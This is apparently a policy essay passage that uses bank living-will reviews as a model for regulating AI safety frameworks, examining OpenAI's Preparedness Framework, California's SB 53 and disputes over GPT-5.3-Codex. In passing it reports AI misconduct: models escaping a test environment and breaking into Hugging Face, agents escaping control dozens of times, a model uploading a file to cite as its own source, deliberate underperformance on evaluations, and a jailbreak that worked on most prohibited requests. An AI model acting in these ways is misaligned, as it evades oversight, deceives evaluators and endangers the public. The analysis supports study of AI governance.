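Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make to implement SB 53. Their report has ties to both the people who will make those choices and the companies that must follow them: one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. Because the act gives no agency the power to set rules for what a framework contains, a firm answer would probably have to come from a lawsuit by the attorney general or from new legislation. Until then, a developer that wants to comply has to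 guess how much detail is enough, as banks complained they had to do before 2016.

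## How would a living-will review of an AI safety framework work, and where does the comparison fail?

A reviewer could read an AI safety framework much as the Federal Reserve and FDIC read JPMorgan's living will, looking for unmeasurable thresholds and decisions the developer has not made in advance. This would work fairly well for a developer's promises about its own conduct. It would work less well for judging how dangerous a model is, because there is no standard unit for measuring danger as there is for cash, and new models appear faster than bank regulators usually finish a review. The comparison is inferred from the bank record, not taken from the AI proposals described below.

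### Five faults to look for

The vague parts of the 2016 bank plans have close equivalents in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company will handle models that could cause severe harm. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development if the model reaches Critical.

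| Fault | Bank plan in 2016 | OpenAI's framework | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without a measure | JPMorgan lacked daily forecasts of its subsidiaries' cash needs | "Long-range autonomy" means carrying out "a long-horizon sequence of actions", with no set length or test | A named test and the score that counts |
| Threshold tied to no action | JPMorgan's playbooks did not link actions to triggers | OpenAI will decide later how long-range autonomy "should influence our governance" | The action that follows, and who takes it |
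| Criteria that leave the decision open | Goldman Sachs left its directors to subjective judgment | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted, "when available and feasible" | Conditions that make outside testing compulsory |
| Safeguards any developer could list | JPMorgan's sale options could fit any business | Examples such as "Limiting credentials" | Which limits apply to which models, and proof that they work |
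| Problems put off until they arise | JPMorgan left obstacles to a sale until the time of the sale | No safeguards specified yet for Critical models | A draft standard by a set date |

Other parts of the framework are specific. One definition of Critical for AI research is a step as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, made in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. It is also clear about who decides. An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

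The framework's general test, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is much looser. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The bank agencies' phrase "not credible" was similarly loose until they explained it.

OpenAI's postponement of the Critical standard was less careless than JPMorgan's, because the framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was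 still rewriting the framework that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A reviewer would also find faults that clearer wording could not fix. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition is precise but too narrow for the purpose of California's SB 53, which sets a much lower threshold. An attack that killed 200 people could count under the law but not under the framework. OpenAI notes that its other precautions cover lesser harms, and it has since published a second framework that may fill the gap.

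### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses such models internally on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

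*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

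The text partly supports both sides. The column listing the required safeguards does not mention autonomy, which favors the critics. The adjacent column, on the danger, describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which favors OpenAI. A separate table on autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area. That could mean any High model, or only a High model that is also autonomous.

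OpenAI had a weaker case on the facts. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. OpenAI's own simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multistage attack scenarios in one test by Irregular, an AI security company.

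OpenAI had classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. A bank examiner would have asked why OpenAI did not apply the same caution to autonomy. The answer mattered in practice because OpenAI also acknowledged that its internal monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterward and would not have been adequate for the safeguards report.

### Did an authority act?

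The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The press has reported no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

The dispute reopened in July, when two other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that these models, at least, clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026). Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack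 qualified.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Neither is under SB 53, and the reported allegations do not concern the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

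Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. California sued after an attack, without first telling the company which parts of its framework to rewrite.

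In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, a claim that would be easier to check (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). According to the Romanian business site Capital.ro (*OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, 2026), the promise comes from the company's second framework, published in May. Under that framework, OpenAI gives each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project could not find these levels for three releases.

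OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. An official could settle much of the dispute by checking whether the ratings exist and whether the company promised to publish them. But the two frameworks do not cover the same risks, so a reviewer would also have to ask which one takes precedence. Bank regulators had asked Wells Fargo a similar question about the two sets of rules for its legal structure.

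### A finding in the form of a bank letter

The invented finding below applies the form of the 2016 letters to the disputed wording, as if a regulator with the necessary powers had written to OpenAI on March 3, 2026.

For example, a regulator could find a framework deficient because it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability, but does not make clear whether the model must also have long-range autonomy. The developer states that it must, but has no robust test for that autonomy, so two members of staff could reach opposite decisions about the same model. The regulator would require a revised framework by June 1, 2026. The revision would have to state whether High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the safeguards and, if not, name the tests for long-range autonomy, the results that count,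 and what the developer will do when results are unclear. It would also have to define "large-scale" by the number of staff, the number of AI agents or the amount of computing power, and name the official who must confirm that the safeguards work before large-scale use begins. The developer would have to apply the revised rule to GPT-5.3-Codex and report the result confidentially. Until the regulator accepted the revision, the developer would have to apply the safeguards to every model with High cybersecurity capability.

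Most of this remedy addresses vagueness, and OpenAI could probably write the definitions in a few days. But it would have to develop a test for autonomy, just as JPMorgan had to build a better model of its cash needs, and three months might not be enough. The letter therefore also asks what OpenAI will do when it cannot tell whether a model is autonomous.

The developer chooses the numbers, as the banks did under their letters, and could choose badly. For instance, it could call a model autonomous only after the model had worked unaided for 500 hours.

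The last sentence of the finding goes further than the 2016 letters, which imposed no restrictions while the banks revised their plans. An AI regulator would have more reason to set a temporary rule than the bank regulators had, because a developer might deploy several new models in three months. The developer would probably object that the regulator had adopted the stricter reading before settling what the text meant. But the developer wrote the text, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it.

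The finding might not have prevented the July attack. The models escaped during a test, which may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". A reviewer who clarified only the condition about autonomy could have missed this more urgent gap. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate precautions for models in research and models in internal use.

### What the bank process relied on

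The 2016 letters worked as part of a larger process with six main elements:

1. A legal test for rejecting an inadequate plan.
2. Expert reviewers with confidential access to the full plan and the bank's staff.
3. Written reasons, with a remedy for each fault.
4. Deadlines for fixing deficiencies, without waiting for the next regular plan.
5. Penalties that could grow if a bank kept failing.
6. Repeated rounds, in which regulators could check promises and clarify their instructions.

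Legislators could create most of these for AI by passing a law. Expert reviewers would take longer, because a government has to recruit them in competition with the companies it supervises. A regulator that had the legal powers without the experts could demand clearer wording but might not notice that a clearly worded safeguard did not work.

### Danger has no common unit

A bank regulator can add a $20 billion shortfall in one subsidiary to a $15 billion shortfall in another, but nobody can combine an AI model's test scores into one measure of danger. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. In Irregular's tests, it succeeded 86% of the time at simulated network attacks, but 72% of the time at finding and exploiting software flaws, down from 80% for an older OpenAI model.

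A test can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound", since someone may later find a better way to use the model. A model may also perform worse because it is being tested, whereas an examiner's count doesn't change how much cash a bank holds. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry.

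The best reply is that a bank's dollar figures also depend on guesses. A subsidiary's cash is easy to count, but the amount it will need in a crisis depends on how customers behave, and Citigroup's estimates were materially inaccurate. A trigger also needs only an agreed test and a cutoff, not a universal unit. OpenAI had set cutoffs on three cybersecurity tests, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability after the model passed all three.

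This reply is convincing about linking results to actions, because a regulator can insist that a developer state what action a score would trigger even if the score is imperfect. It is less convincing about where to set the threshold, because OpenAI warned that doing well on all three tests does not prove that a model has High capability. A regulator would also struggle to compare developers that use different tests. It could require a common set, as the bank agencies did with their tables on derivatives, but developers might then train their models to do well or badly on those tests.

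### Models change faster than reviews

The agencies took almost nine months on average to comment on early living wills, and they now normally have twelve. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A nine-month review that began then would have ended in November, after the company had put out a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Developers also make small updates to released models almost every week, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

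A regulator could avoid much of this problem by reviewing the framework instead of each model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in use sixteen months later, so a yearly review could have kept up with it. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, similarly argues that rules should apply to the company, including its internal processes, because "the model" changes too quickly. The bank agencies also worked much faster when they had only a few faults to check, as with Wells Fargo's final revision.

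A yearly schedule would still miss sudden changes, such as a model nearing the Critical threshold before OpenAI had finished its new framework. The regulator would also need a deadline tied to the technology. For example, a developer might have to submit its safeguards for the next threshold as soon as a model came within a set distance of it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI would like these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. A regulator that wanted to read them before training continued would have to do so within days or weeks, or rely on reviewers already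 inside the company.

Because AI developers release models so often, a regulator that reviewed their safety frameworks frequently could learn from real cases much sooner than the bank agencies could. The largest US banks have never had to use their living wills, but an AI developer uses its framework with every major model. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex exposed the unclear wording in OpenAI's framework within ten months of its publication.

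### Examiners and embedded evaluators

Bank supervisors examine the largest banks throughout the year, and can ask for records and question staff even when nothing has gone wrong. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October 2026, about three months after the Hugging Face attack. According to the state's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

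OpenAI has also begun to disclose more voluntarily. In September it described six previously unreported incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one from October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. An examiner with regular access might have learned of this within weeks instead of eleven months.

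Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could close part of this gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The evaluators could start without a new law and may know more about AI than most government examiners.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company would be less independent than bank examiners, who work for the government and have a legal right to enter. The evaluators would need the company's agreement to get in. Much of their effectiveness would depend on who chooses and pays them, whether they can see internal messages and unreleased models, and whether they can contact a regulator without permission. Even on generous terms, they could report that a framework was too vague but could not reject it, so they would be more useful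 if a regulator could act on their findings.

### Expertise and secrecy

The US government may not have enough people who could do these reviews. In June 2026 Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any experience with frontier AI. He also wrote that officials had hired someone with that experience to run CAISI and fired him within days, and that the rest of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. The newsletter has a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests that Ball has a tie to the company.

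AI regulators would have to learn on the job, as bank regulators did, but governments have shown that they can recruit capable testers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way around its safeguards. It found a single message that worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, given up to 200 attempts at each.

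Reviewers can find some faults without technical knowledge. For example, a lawyer who has never trained a model can see that a framework requires no action when a threshold is crossed. The regulator needs scientists to decide whether a test measures the right thing, and it could bring them in for that part of the review.

Publishing more detail could also help attackers. OpenAI prepared an internal report on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and left some information out of the public version for this reason. AI developers could do what banks do with living wills, and give the full document to the regulator and a summary to the public.

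The feedback letters would be harder to handle, because if a regulator published a finding that a safeguard had failed, attackers could exploit the weakness until the developer fixed it. The regulator could publish its criticism of the framework's wording immediately and withhold the technical evidence until the safeguard was fixed. The bank agencies sometimes redacted the phrases they considered too vague, but an AI regulator would have little reason to do so because AI frameworks are already public.

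### Who wants this kind of review?

OpenAI has asked for more regulation, within limits. After the July attack, it urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Earlier in the year, it had proposed a federal system in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would recommend safeguards but "not approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks.

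*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers produce detailed safety documentation and suggests that a federal body could certify it. It draws examples from nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. It also cites research on Japan before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, where formal compliance hid safety problems that people preferred to overlook. A regulator that only checked whether a framework contained the right numbers could miss safety problems in the same way.

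Ball opposes a central regulator because he thinks it is unlikely to adapt quickly enough. In his 2025 proposal, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition might produce better methods than a single agency would, but it could also lead developers to seek the most lenient certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

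President Trump, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks argue more broadly that the AI industry does not need new laws or regulations to make its technology safe, according to The Indian Express. Better reviewers or shorter deadlines would not answer that objection.

The Trump administration has nevertheless intervened in model releases. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, although it had no specific legal authority to block a release and no set threshold for blocking one (Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). By June, Ball complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

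A review modeled on living wills would at least have a legal test and written reasons. It would differ from licensing because the regulator would judge the developer's framework without having to approve each model. That difference could disappear if the penalty for a rejected framework were a ban on using new models. If the penalty were much weaker, a developer might find it easier to accept it than to write a clear framework.
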